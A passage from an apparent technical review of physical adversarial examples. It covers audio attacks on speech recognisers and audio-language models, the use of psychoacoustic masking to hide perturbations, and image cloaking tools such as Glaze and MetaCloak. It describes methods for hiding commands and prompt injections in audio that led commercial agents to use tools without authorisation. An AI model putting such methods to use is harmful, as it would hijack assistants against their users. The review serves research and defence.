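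All six combinations reached 100% success, but the perturbation power they needed varied widely. For "ok google" on the cello clip, the perturbation was almost as powerful as the music. An attacker who can accept some failures can sometimes use a much weaker perturbation. For the same phrase on the pop song, succeeding five times in ten took only about a quarter of the power needed to succeed every time.

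For every phrase, the attack worked with a quieter perturbation on the pop song than on the cello. (One sentence in Yakura and Sakuma's paper states the reverse, but the paper's figures and explanation both support the result given here.) Their explanation, taken from *CommanderSong*, is that speech sounds in the singing help to form the target phrase. Two clips are too few to test this, since they differ in much more than the presence of a singer.

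Yakura and Sakuma repeated the "hello world" attack with parts of the simulation left out. Without the impulse responses, the SNR of a working example fell from 9.3 to −4.2 dB on the cello clip and from 11.8 to −3.8 dB on the song. The perturbation then had 2.6 and 2.4 times the power of the music, instead of 12% and 7%. Simulating rooms therefore cut the power needed by factors of about 22 and 36. The attack succeeded only with all three parts or with the filter and noise together, so the impulse responses worked only with both of the others. The filter and noise may work without the impulse responses because optimising against noise yields a perturbation strong enough to withstand the fairly weak echo at half a metre.

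Yakura and Sakuma then asked 25 people to listen to each of the six fully successful examples. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, which they described as fuzzy music or a bad phone connection. Nobody made out the target phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. When given a list of eight phrases, most still said they could not tell. The others made 46 guesses across the six tests, of which six (13%) were right, about what random guessing would give.

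### Choosing examples in the room where they will be tested

The 100% figures depend on how Yakura and Sakuma chose the examples. For each clip and phrase, they played 500 intermediate versions from the optimisation ten times each, which took more than 18 hours in a quiet room. They then reported the quietest version that succeeded all ten times.

Schönherr and colleagues object that this requires physical access to the room and ties the attack to one set-up. The objection applies to how the examples were selected but not to how they were optimised, because the gradient steps used impulse responses from public databases and nothing from the meeting room. An attacker could choose examples in one room and use them in another, but the experiment did not test this, so it does not show how well they would work in a room the attacker has never entered. Yakura and Sakuma also used the same plays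 to choose the examples and to score them, so the true success rates may be somewhat below 100%, and ten plays are too few to rule this out.

### Imperio and the unknown room

Schönherr and colleagues designed their attack, Imperio, to work in unknown rooms. Their target, Kaldi, is a hybrid recogniser, in which a neural network estimates how likely each speech sound is at each moment and a separate search finds the most likely sequence of words. The attack optimises the audio over the randomly drawn simulated rooms described earlier. Another simulated room response is fixed at the start and used only for checking. The optimisation stops when Kaldi returns the target phrase under that response, or after 2,000 steps.

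They made 20 examples for each setting, discarded those too loud to play without clipping, and played the others five times each. They measured the word error rate against the target phrase, so a lower rate means a better attack. The first tests were in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres with adjustable acoustics. The published coordinates place the loudspeaker about three metres from the microphone, six times as far as in Yakura and Sakuma's test.

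The table shows how the results changed with reverberation time and the length of the simulated impulse responses. At 16 kHz, 512 samples cover the first 32 milliseconds of echo, and 8,192 samples cover about half a second. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 20 examples Kaldi transcribed perfectly.

| Reverberation time | 512 samples | 1,024 samples | 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% (5) | 34.9% (5) | 33.3% (2) |
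| 0.51 s | 68.9% (1) | 56.4% (2) | 42.0% (2) |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% (0) | 88.0% (0) | 68.7% (2) |

Longer simulated echoes helped most in the more reverberant settings, where the late echoes that the short responses omit are stronger. But they made the computation take four times as long and lowered the average SNR over short segments from 7.6 to 3.2 dB, which means the perturbation had nearly three times the power.

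The number of perfect transcriptions matters more to an attacker than the average error, because a command with one wrong word may do nothing. At most a quarter of the examples were transcribed perfectly in any setting. Schönherr and colleagues reply that an attacker needs only one good example and can make many and keep the best. But they identified the best ones by playing them in the target room, the same step they criticise in Yakura and Sakuma's work. To avoid this step, an attacker would have to rank the examples in simulation or in another room, and the ranking would have to hold in the target room.

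Yakura and Sakuma report a 100% success rate for the best of 500 versions of each phrase, while Schönherr and colleagues report 0% to 25% across every example they made and could play. This difference in reporting probably explains much of the gap, though the distances and the recognisers also differ.

### Distance and blocked sound

Moving the microphone from one to six metres away did not steadily weaken the attack. At a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, the error rate generally rose with distance, but for examples made without a limit based on human hearing, it fell again at the longer distances. Late echoes hardly depend on distance, so once they dominate the recording, moving the microphone further away may change little.

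Schönherr and colleagues also tested their attack in three ordinary rooms, first with a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone and then with the path blocked. To block it, they put the loudspeaker under a table in the lecture and meeting rooms, and outside the office with the door open.

| Room | Floor area | Reverberation time | Error, clear path | Error, blocked | Perfect, clear | Perfect, blocked |
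|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room | 77 m² | 0.80 s | 40.0% | 71.3% | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room | 38 m² | 0.74 s | 55.3% | 62.0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Office | 31 m² | 0.64 s | 74.0% | 82.7% | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

With a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone, the attack worked best in the most reverberant room, so reverberation time alone does not predict success. Distance may explain part of this. According to the published coordinates, the loudspeaker was furthest from the microphone in the office, at 3.7 metres. It was closest in the meeting room, at 1.9 metres, but the attack still did worse there than in the lecture room, where the distance was 2.9 metres.

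Blocking the direct path between the loudspeaker and the microphone made the attack less successful everywhere. The true effect in the lecture and meeting rooms may be larger than the results suggest, because the loudspeaker under the table was also closer to the microphone than the one in the open. The attack succeeded only once from outside the office, which shows that it can work without a direct path but not that an attacker could rely on it.

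### Simulated rooms against measured ones

Schönherr and colleagues conclude that examples made only with simulated rooms are more robust than those made with real measurements. They compared a generic attack, which drew from a wide range of rooms, with one adapted to their laboratory. The generic attack had lower error rates, at 42% against 65% for speech clips, 61% against 63% for music and 72% against 85% for birdsong. Each attack produced six perfect transcriptions in 60 examples, although five of the generic attack's six were speech clips.

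However, the experiment does not really compare simulation with measurement, because both attacks used simulated rooms for their gradient steps. The adapted attack drew its rooms from a narrower range and used the response measured in the laboratory only to decide when to stop. The narrower range also excluded the laboratory itself, since it allowed ceilings of 3 to 5 metres and the laboratory's was about 2.8 metres high.

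The results support drawing from a wide range when the attacker's knowledge of the room is imprecise. They do not show whether measured responses would work better in the gradient steps, where Yakura and Sakuma used them. They also do not contradict the earlier argument that a wider distribution makes an attack harder, because that argument applies only when the narrow distribution contains the test conditions.

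Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020), in *Metamorph*, attacked DeepSpeech over the air and, like Yakura and Sakuma, relied on measured room responses. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes their perturbations as resembling background sound. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, made examples for a particular room and used a model of human hearing to limit the perturbation.

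Schönherr and colleagues say that Szurley and Kolter tested their examples only in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb reflections. Schönherr and colleagues consider this equivalent to feeding the file straight into the recogniser, which is a slight overstatement because the sound still has to pass through a loudspeaker and a microphone. But the test does not measure the effect of echo, which is the hardest part of the problem in most rooms.

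### Current speech recognisers

Imperio needs only a gradient from the recogniser's output back to its input, so Schönherr and colleagues expected the method to work on recognisers that use a single network to turn sound into text. Protopopov tried a similar approach on one of these, wav2vec 2.0, with a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's built-in microphone. Each optimisation step averaged over more than 700 simulated rooms.

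The best adversarial example produced the exact target phrase in four of ten plays, with a word error rate of 9%. Successes fell to two without the device filter in the simulation, to one without the random time shifts, and to none without the simulated rooms.

That best example included a moderate penalty on audible noise. Without the penalty, the full method never produced the exact phrase, and its word error rate was 44%. Protopopov had expected the penalty to weaken the attack. The penalised example probably did better because it was optimised for 11.5 hours rather than one. The procedure raises the penalty only after the sound has given the right phrase in every simulated room, and each increase brings another round of optimisation. The example had therefore passed in more than 700 simulated rooms, yet its success rate was only 40%, which shows how much the simulation still left out.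 Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise.

Untargeted attacks have an easier task, because any wrong words will do. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that alters feature vectors instead of adding noise to the waveform. A trained network turns the speech into a series of these vectors, and after the attack alters them, a vocoder (a network that generates sound from such features) turns them back into speech. The optimisation made Whisper-small less likely to produce the correct transcription. It also penalised energy above 6,000 Hz and abrupt changes in the features.

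For the physical test, Liao and colleagues played 100 English sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate, now measured against what the speaker said, was 7.45% for the unaltered speech and 78.23% for the altered speech. The low rate for unaltered speech rules out playback as the main cause of the errors in the altered speech. The vocoder is an unlikely cause too, because the error rate on files was only 6.6% when they ran the method without its attack loss. The paper does not name the recogniser used for the recordings. The phones always faced the loudspeaker, which played at a fixed volume.

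The method's success without a simulated room does not establish that EOT is unnecessary for untargeted attacks. Changes to speech features may survive a room better than added noise does. In tests on audio files, a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, reduced the error rate the attack caused on Whisper-small only from 75% to 68%, while the rate for ordinary projected gradient descent fell from 61% to 16%. But Liao and colleagues did not play any of the competing attacks aloud, so the physical result could be due as much to the easier goal and the favourable set-up as to the use of features.

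The file tests don't reliably show which attacks would survive playback. Muting Whisper, an attack that puts a short sound before the speech to suppress the transcription, caused the highest error rate on Whisper-small, at 99.5%. The low-pass filter reduced that to 7.5%, close to the rate for unaltered speech. A loudspeaker doesn't filter sound in exactly the same way, but an attack this sensitive to filtering needs a playback test before anyone can call it a physical threat.

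### Speaker verification

A speaker verification system decides whether a voice belongs to a particular person. An attacker tries to make it accept someone else's voice, and often has to do so through its microphone. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) argues that earlier attacks on these systems did not account enough for how playback changes the perturbation. It models playback with a neural network, the "neural replay simulator", instead of a formula for the room. The network learns from pairs of original and replayed recordings to predict how a new sound will change when played back.

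Such a simulator can include effects that convolution cannot describe, like the distortion of a small loudspeaker at high volume. But it may be inaccurate for devices and rooms that are not in its training recordings. Even a network that predicts the replayed sound well may give the attacker a poor gradient, as Sitawarin and colleagues' trained networks did with images. For echo, a learned simulator would have to be compared with ordinary convolution, for which the exact gradient is available.

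### Audio-language models

An audio-language model takes sound as well as text, so it can answer spoken questions or act on spoken requests. Much of the research on adversarial audio for these models aims to bypass their safeguards. Other work aims to make them detect a command that nobody spoke, which is closer to the attacks on speech recognisers.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio with full access to its parameters. They optimised two or four seconds of noise, without hiding it in music or speech, until the model responded with a phrase such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The noise had a peak of 1% or 10% of the maximum amplitude. When the model received the noise as a file, the attack worked for all three target phrases and every setting, in ten out of ten random runs. The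 researchers note that their basic scenario omits protections such as dedicated wake-word detection or a password for sending money.

For playback, Sadasivan and colleagues added three random changes to the optimisation. One cuts the noise at a random point and swaps the two parts, to prepare it for a model that starts processing the audio partway through. The others add noise and apply SpecAugment, a standard training method that blanks out parts of the spectrum. They report that the attacks also work through the air. None of the three changes simulates a room's echo, the only component that was essential to Protopopov's attack. Echo may matter less here because the commands are short and noise may be easier to make robust when no original speech competes with it, but checking this would require a test in several rooms.

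Another attack uses noise designed to be played while a user is speaking, so that the model mishears the user. At a peak of 1%, this noise is only slightly more harmful than random noise of comparable size. In tests on audio files, the word error rate was 28% with the adversarial noise and 21% with the random noise.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked the same model with one perturbation that works on many recordings. The attacker needs access only to the encoder, the part that turns sound into vectors for the language model. They first synthesised a spoken version of the command and computed its encoder vectors $H_1,\dots,H_L$, one for each short stretch of time. Then they solved

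$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta)_i,\,H_i\big)\Big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_j|\delta_j|\le 0.02$$

where $E(x+\delta)_i$ is the encoder's vector for the altered recording at position $i$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a low loss means that the encoder represents the recording much as it represents the command.

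On recordings from three collections not used in the optimisation, the average success rate was 92.6% for "Unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen". Random noise of the same maximum size never worked. Ziv and colleagues cite sound injected into the physical environment as a reason for concern, but they tested only files. Their objective averages over recordings, not transformations, and compares the vectors position by position, so it does not prepare the perturbation for a delay or an echo. In images, universal perturbations were not automatically robust to rotation either.

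*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that alters recordings a user might ask an assistant to transcribe or describe. The alterations made the assistant do something the attacker had chosen, such as refuse the request or start a web search. Across 13 models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the type of behaviour. The tests used user instructions that had not been used to create the alterations.

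Examples that had worked on local models also triggered unauthorised tool use in three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, in 58%, 65% and 41% of cases. The lowest rate was for a model that shared only its audio encoder with the one used to make the examples.

Chen and colleagues tested the commercial agents through their programming interfaces and did not test physical devices. This is realistic for a recording that a user uploads, because the sound never passes through a room, but it does not show what would happen if someone played the recording near a smart speaker. Playback is especially relevant to this attack because it disguises the perturbation as reverberation, by convolving the recording with a short learned response instead of adding noise. A real room would convolve the result with its own impulse response, so the model would receive the combined effect of both echoes.

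## Keeping the added sound hard to hear

A perturbation that has to survive a loudspeaker and a room usually needs to be stronger than one given to the model directly as a file, so people in the room can hear it. Athalye and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in images by measuring the change to an image in the LAB colour space, where distances roughly match the differences people see. For sound, attackers use masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies.

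### Why a small amplitude can still be audible

A max-norm budget limits how much any sample can change, but the limit is the same throughout the recording. Suppose the limit is 1% of the speech's peak amplitude. A loud vowel may hide a change of that size. But if the background noise in a pause reaches only 0.1% of the peak, the perturbation there can have ten times the amplitude of the noise.

How loud a tone must be for a person to hear it also depends on its frequency. A standard formula puts the threshold in silence at about 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, so a 3,300 Hz tone is audible at about a twenty-fifth of the amplitude that a 100 Hz tone needs.

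*On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* compares the usual measure of distortion with a stricter one that matches listeners' judgements better. For its five examples, the usual measure gives −48 to −57 dB, while the stricter one gives −25 to −40 dB, which indicates more distortion.

### From spectrum to masking threshold

Qin and colleagues calculate how loud a perturbation can be at each frequency and moment before a listener should notice it. They cut the original recording into overlapping frames of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds at 16 kHz) and compute the power at each frequency. Because the playback volume is unknown, they set the strongest frequency to 96 dB and measure the others relative to it.

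They then look for maskers, the frequencies loud enough to hide others. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, be loud enough to hear in silence, and be the strongest frequency within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.

Each masker hides sounds at its own frequency and, to a lesser extent, on either side. For a masker of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz, their formulas give these thresholds:

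| Frequency | Distance from the masker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| About 850 Hz | 1 Bark below | 45 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 72 dB |
| About 1,165 Hz | 1 Bark above | 59 dB |

For a masker of 40 dB or less, the masking threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark on both sides of the masker's frequency. Above 40 dB, masking extends further towards higher frequencies than lower ones, and this asymmetry grows with the masker's level.

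Finally, they add the powers of all the individual thresholds and the threshold in silence to get the global masking threshold. If two maskers each give a threshold of 50 dB at some frequency, the global threshold there is about 53 dB.

### The penalty for audible energy

The attack minimises the recogniser's loss plus $\alpha$ times a penalty for perturbation energy above the threshold:

$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

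Here $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level in frequency bin $k$, $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold of the original recording, and $B$ is the number of bins. This is a hinge penalty, which is zero up to the threshold and rises in proportion to the excess above it. With three bins, it might look like this:

| Bin | Perturbation | Threshold | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 dB | 60 dB | 0 |
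| 2 | 38 dB | 30 dB | 8 dB |
| 3 | 20 dB | 26 dB | 0 |

The penalty is 8/3 ≈ 2.7. The loudest part of the perturbation, in the first bin, adds nothing to the penalty because the original sound hides it. Only the second bin contributes to the penalty's gradient, so the attacker remains free to use the other two bins.

In practice, Qin and colleagues compute the penalty on power instead of decibels, because the logarithm made the optimisation unstable. The second bin then contributes $10^{3.8}-10^{3}\approx5{,}300$. The same 8 dB excess over a threshold of 60 dB would contribute 1,000 times as much, although both excesses might be about equally audible. This version therefore mainly reduces excesses in the loud parts of the recording and may leave small ones in the quiet parts.

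### Three stages

Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise this penalty from the start, because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while also fooling the recogniser. So they worked in stages.

The first stage looks for a fairly small perturbation that makes the recogniser return the target sentence. At each step, the attack plays the sound in one randomly chosen simulated room. It starts with a max-norm budget of 2,000 out of 32,767 and tightens it as the attack succeeds, which at this stage only requires success in a single room.

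The second stage makes the example robust. It raises the limit on the added sound's amplitude by 300 or 400, about 1% of the maximum amplitude, and then keeps it fixed. The attack now counts as successful only if the speech recognizer transcribes the audio as the target sentence in all ten newly drawn rooms.

The third stage starts from the robust example with the smaller budget and adds the masking penalty. The attack raises $\alpha$ when the example works in at least four of ten random rooms and lowers it when the example keeps failing. A final round restarts with a very small $\alpha$ and raises it only after the example works in eight of ten rooms.

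The attack left out the simulated rooms for examples meant to work only as files. After the first stage, $\alpha$ started at 0.05. The attack multiplied $\alpha$ by 1.2 every 20 steps if the example was working, and by 0.8 every 50 steps if the example was failing.

The penalty uses the masking threshold of the original recording, before any echo. Qin and colleagues argue that a room changes the perturbation and the original in similar ways, so a perturbation masked in the file should stay roughly masked in the room. This argument is weaker when the room changes the strength of neighbouring frequencies by different amounts. The echo in the earlier example reduced a 1,700 Hz tone to 20% of its direct strength, but it would raise an 1,800 Hz tone to 180%. A perturbation at 1,800 Hz would gain 19 dB relative to a masker at 1,700 Hz.

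### Results on the Lingvo recogniser

The attacks were on Lingvo, which uses a single neural network to turn spectra into text. When the masked examples were fed to Lingvo directly as audio files, it transcribed all 1,000 clips tested as the exact target sentence. Qin and colleagues then tested 100 clips in 100 simulated rooms that they had not used in the optimisation. The table shows how many transcriptions match the speaker's words for unaltered speech, and how many match the target sentence for the altered clips.

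| Audio | Exact sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Masked, made for files | 0% | – |
| Robust, budget raised by 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Robust, budget raised by 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Robust with masking | 49.65% | 22.98% |

Lingvo transcribed the robust examples as their target sentences twice as often as it transcribed ordinary speech correctly. It had never been adapted to the test rooms, whereas the attack had been optimised on 1,000 similar ones. Adding the masking penalty reduced the attack's success rate by 13 percentage points.

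The success rate with the penalty was probably lower than the reported 49.65%. For 19% of the robust examples, the attack never reached eight successes in ten rooms after adding the penalty. The paper's wording suggests that the 49.65% covers only the other 81%. Counting the 19% as failures would lower the rate to about 40%.

An example can also pass a check in eight of ten rooms without working 80% of the time. One that works in half of all rooms has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the attack runs for thousands of steps, any of which could produce a pass.

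### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues ran two online listening studies, one for the file-only examples and one for the robust ones. They asked listeners whether a clip contained any noise, which of two clips was the original, and whether two clips were identical. The first study had 80 participants, and the researchers excluded three for failing control questions. The table shows shares of answers, and guessing would give 50% in the middle column.

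| Audio | Heard noise | Identified the original | Heard a difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: unaltered | 19% | – | 15% |
| First study: Carlini and Wagner's method | 66% | 82% | 76% |
| First study: masked | 23% | 66% | 24% |
| Second study: unaltered | 6% | – | – |
| Second study: robust | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Second study: robust with masking | 83% | 89% | 71% |

Masking almost completely hid the added sound in audio files. When heard on its own, a masked example was not statistically significantly noisier to listeners than unaltered speech (23% versus 19%). Listeners who could compare it with the original still told the two apart more often than chance.

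Masking helped much less for robust examples. Listeners found the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one 91% of the time, but they still heard noise in 83% of cases. The drop from 19% to 6% for unaltered speech shows how much the other clips in a test affect listeners' judgments, since clean speech sounds cleaner next to obviously noisy examples. A figure for adversarial audio therefore means little without the figure for unaltered audio from the same test.

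Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their robust examples did not fully work over the air, even though they worked in simulated rooms. Imperio, which also used hearing thresholds, produced some perfect transcriptions in real rooms, but on a different kind of recogniser.

### One loop instead of several stages

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, optimized for robustness and imperceptibility in a single loop. At each step, they added faint noise to the example, made eight copies, passed each through a different room response and shifted it by a random offset. A neural network generated new room responses at every step. The loss included a masking penalty from the start, and the penalty's weight rose after a run of successes and fell after 100 failures in a row. Their masking model distinguished tonal maskers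 from noise-like ones, which hide more sound, whereas Qin and colleagues had treated every masker as tonal to be safe.

They attacked a recogniser from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit, using 50 clips and four target phrases. They compared four versions of the attack, limiting the perturbation with either masking or the Euclidean norm, each with and without simulated rooms. The table shows simulated results and the judgements of 25 listeners, who rated unaltered speech as clean 82% of the time.

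| Version | Found an example | Word error rate in simulated rooms | SNR | Rated clean | Quality rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 94.5% | 100% | 22.7 dB | 14% | 2.58 |
| Masking | 95.5% | 100% | 7.1 dB | 36% | 1.18 |
| Euclidean norm, rooms | 71.5% | 36.5% | 15.6 dB | 2% | 3.68 |
| Masking, rooms | 76.5% | 26.4% | 3.6 dB | 6% | 2.56 |

The first two rows show that SNR can be misleading. The masked perturbations had about 37 times as much power relative to the speech, yet listeners preferred them.

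Masking also lowered the error rate in simulated rooms. Ettenhofer and colleagues suggest that masking makes the optimisation easier than the Euclidean norm does. That fits the SNR figures, which show that masking let the robust attack use about 16 times as much power. Even so, listeners rated the combined version as clean only 6% of the time and never judged it identical to the original. As in Yakura and Sakuma's listening test, people noticed something was wrong but hardly ever made out any of the target phrase.

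Generating new rooms at every step helped. For the phrase "please open the door", examples made this way without masking gave the exact phrase in 86% of simulated tests. The rate fell to 46% with a fixed pool of 128 responses from different rooms, and to 18% with a pool of 32.

In a real office, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, none of the versions produced the exact target phrase. The word error rate was 94.8% for the robust version and 97.4% for the combined one. One table in the paper labels these figures differently, but the text and two other tables support this reading. When Ettenhofer and colleagues narrowed the simulated reverberation times to 0.4–0.5 seconds, which seemed to match the office, the robust version succeeded in 8.4% of plays. Two of the 50 clips succeeded every time.

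These results don't show whether one loop is better than several stages, because the experiment did not test Qin and colleagues' staged attack on the same recogniser. Protopopov, who also used a single loop, aimed for a masking weight of 1 but stopped at 0.15 because the number of steps needed grew exponentially with the weight.

### Stricter and looser thresholds

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked software that removes background noise from speech. They lowered every masking threshold by 12 dB, to a quarter of the amplitude, because listeners in earlier studies could still hear masked perturbations. They also used the fact that a loud sound hides quieter ones shortly before and after it. After each step of the attack, they reduced the perturbation at any frequency where it exceeded the threshold, instead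 of adding a penalty.

For simulated playback, they required the perturbation to stay below the threshold after the room's echo was added, which avoids Qin and colleagues' approximation but is harder to compute. They did this for one known room at a time. Audio and multimedia experts generally could not hear the perturbations, although results varied between people and clips. But these attacks were untargeted, which is easier because they only had to make the output unintelligible. When an attack aimed to make the software output a chosen sentence, the result could score well on an automatic measure without sounding like that sentence.

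*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) instead loosens the limit, testing offsets of 0, 10, 20 and 40 dB above the masking threshold. An offset of 40 dB allows 100 times the amplitude, so readers who know that an attack uses masking can tell little about how audible it is unless they also know the offset.

### Perturbations that sound like reverberation

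An attacker can also let people hear the change but make it sound natural. *ClearMask* (2025) cites hearing research finding that people do not notice reverberation that fades quickly.

*AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) splits a recording into short segments, roughly one per speech sound, and convolves each with its own artificial room response. The optimisation starts each response from a real one and penalises departures from it. When the audio was supplied as files, the attack reached its target at least 95% of the time in keyword spotting, speaker identification and speech recognition.

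Thirty volunteers scored how likely each clip was to be adversarial. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off score where the share of adversarial clips listeners miss equals the share of clean clips they wrongly flag. Guessing gives 50%, and a higher rate means the attack is harder to hear.

| Perturbation | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Added, max-norm limit | 7% |
| Added, Euclidean penalty | 6% |
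| Added, masking | 28% |
| Added, masking, adapted to a filter | 7% |
| Reverberation | 37% |
| Reverberation, adapted to the filter | 22% |

The filter removes the parts of a sound that people cannot hear. At the strongest settings, it reduced the success rate of ordinary masked perturbations to zero. When Chen and colleagues included the filter in the optimisation, masked attacks again succeeded at least 92% of the time, but the perturbations became easy to hear. Reverberation lost less of its disguise because it did not depend on being inaudible.

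The comparison favours reverberation in one respect, because listeners compared those examples with speech that already had natural reverberation, not with the dry original. The SNR also depends on the reference. It was 18.7 to 30.3 dB against the reverberated speech but below −4 dB against the original. Chen and colleagues report that reverberation also gave better sound quality than added noise in their later attack on audio-language models, again compared with a reverberated reference. In *AdvReverb*, listeners heard the clips through loudspeakers, but the success rates were measured on files, so the hidden perturbations might not survive playback in a real room.

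Liao and colleagues' attack on speech features, which did survive playback, also avoids added noise. In one pair of clips, the spectra of the original and altered speech had a correlation of 0.97, but people might still hear a difference.

*Hearing Without Noticing?* tests audibility and physical playback together. Its attack hides the command in music chosen to suit it and adds a loss term based on what listeners pay attention to. The attack targeted five commercial speech recognition services and three voice assistants without access to their parameters. In a study with 200 people, 55.6% mistook the physically played examples for ordinary audio, an improvement of more than 20% over earlier methods.

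## Protecting pictures and voices from generative models

Artists and speakers can protect their work by adding the same kind of perturbation to a file before publishing it. Someone with about 20 pictures by one painter can train an image generator to imitate the painter's style, and a voice-cloning model needs only a few seconds of speech. People still see the same painting or hear the same voice in the altered file, but a model should fail to edit, imitate or clone it. Below, the protector is the person who alters the file, and the copier is the person who takes it.

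### The order of moves

A camera or a room weakens a perturbation by accident. A copier does so on purpose, and only after the protector has finished. If the protector uses EOT, the two of them solve these problems in turn:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(t(x+\delta))\right],\qquad g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ L(g(x+\delta^*))$$

The loss $L$ is high when the model's output is useless to the copier. $T$ is the transformation distribution the protector chose, and $G$ is everything the copier can do to the file, including with software released years later.

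A high average success rate means less when a copier can try several transformations and check the results. If a protection holds under nine of ten equally likely transformations, a random one defeats it 10% of the time, but a copier who tries all ten defeats it every time. Optimising for the worst case helps only if the transformation the copier chooses is among those the protector optimised against.

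*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) argues that artists' disadvantage is inherent. Once someone has downloaded a picture, the artist can no longer change its protection, and uploading a better-protected version does not remove the old one from internet archives. In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had made the same argument about face recognition.

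### Three designs for pictures

PhotoGuard protects a photograph from editing. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, designed it against Stable Diffusion, which edits a picture's latent code by removing noise in many steps. The simpler version of PhotoGuard moves the latent code towards that of a plain grey picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|E(x+\delta)-z_{\text{grey}}\|_2^2$$

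Here $E$ is the encoder, $z_{\text{grey}}$ is the code of the grey picture, and the budget $\epsilon$ was 16 out of 255. The model then can't use the content of the original picture, but it still follows the written instruction. A stronger version optimises through the editing process itself, so that the edited picture comes out grey. The full gradient did not fit into the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so Salman and colleagues computed it through only a few steps of that process.

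One test compared 60 edits of protected pictures with edits of the unprotected originals, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The score was 0.58 for the simpler version of the protection and 0.50 for the stronger one. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75, so part of the difference would appear after any small change to the input.

Glaze protects an artist's style from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of new pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, first use a generator to repaint the artwork $x$ in a very different style $S$. They then look for a small perturbation that makes the original resemble the repainted version $\Omega(x,S)$ in the model's feature space:

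$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,S))\|_2^2+\alpha\max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\ 0\right)$$

$\Phi$ computes the features, and LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. The second term is a hinge penalty like the one used for masking. Because both pictures show the same scene, the perturbation mostly changes features related to style. A model trained on the perturbed pictures should associate the artist's name with the wrong style.

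*MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) perturbs photographs of a person to protect them from DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of one subject. The perturbation has to work on a model that the copier has yet to train, and it will affect that training. To approximate that training, MetaCloak uses five surrogate models at different stages of training. At each step, it trains one surrogate briefly on the protected photographs, applies a random transformation to the photographs, and adjusts the perturbation to raise the surrogate's error.

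Of the three, only MetaCloak uses EOT.

| System | Protects against | Budget | Transformations in the optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Editing a photograph | Max-norm, 16 of 255 | None |
| Glaze | Imitating an artist's style | LPIPS, 0.05 | None |
| MetaCloak | Generating pictures of a person | Max-norm, 11 of 255 | Blur, flip, crop, resize |

MetaCloak's optimisation took about three hours on a graphics processor for each set of photographs. Glaze took just over a minute per artwork.

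### Results after cropping, resizing and compression

Salman and colleagues concede that cropping, rotating or filtering a picture may defeat PhotoGuard. They suggest methods such as EOT as a remedy but did not test any of them.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against noise and JPEG compression by asking artists whether the protection had succeeded. Without any processing, artists rated it successful 93% to 94% of the time. The rate stayed above 87% after noise or compression, and above 85% when the imitator also tried to repair the loss of quality. However, artists counted a poor-quality imitation as a success for Glaze, so the figures after processing include the effect of damage that the processing itself caused.

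Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs after blurring them, flipping half at random, and cropping all of them to the centre and resizing them. The table shows how confident a face detector was that the generated pictures contained a face, and how closely the faces matched the real person. Anti-DreamBooth is an earlier protection against the same fine-tuning method.

| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Face detection | Match with the person |
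|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.903 | 0.435 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.928 | 0.524 |
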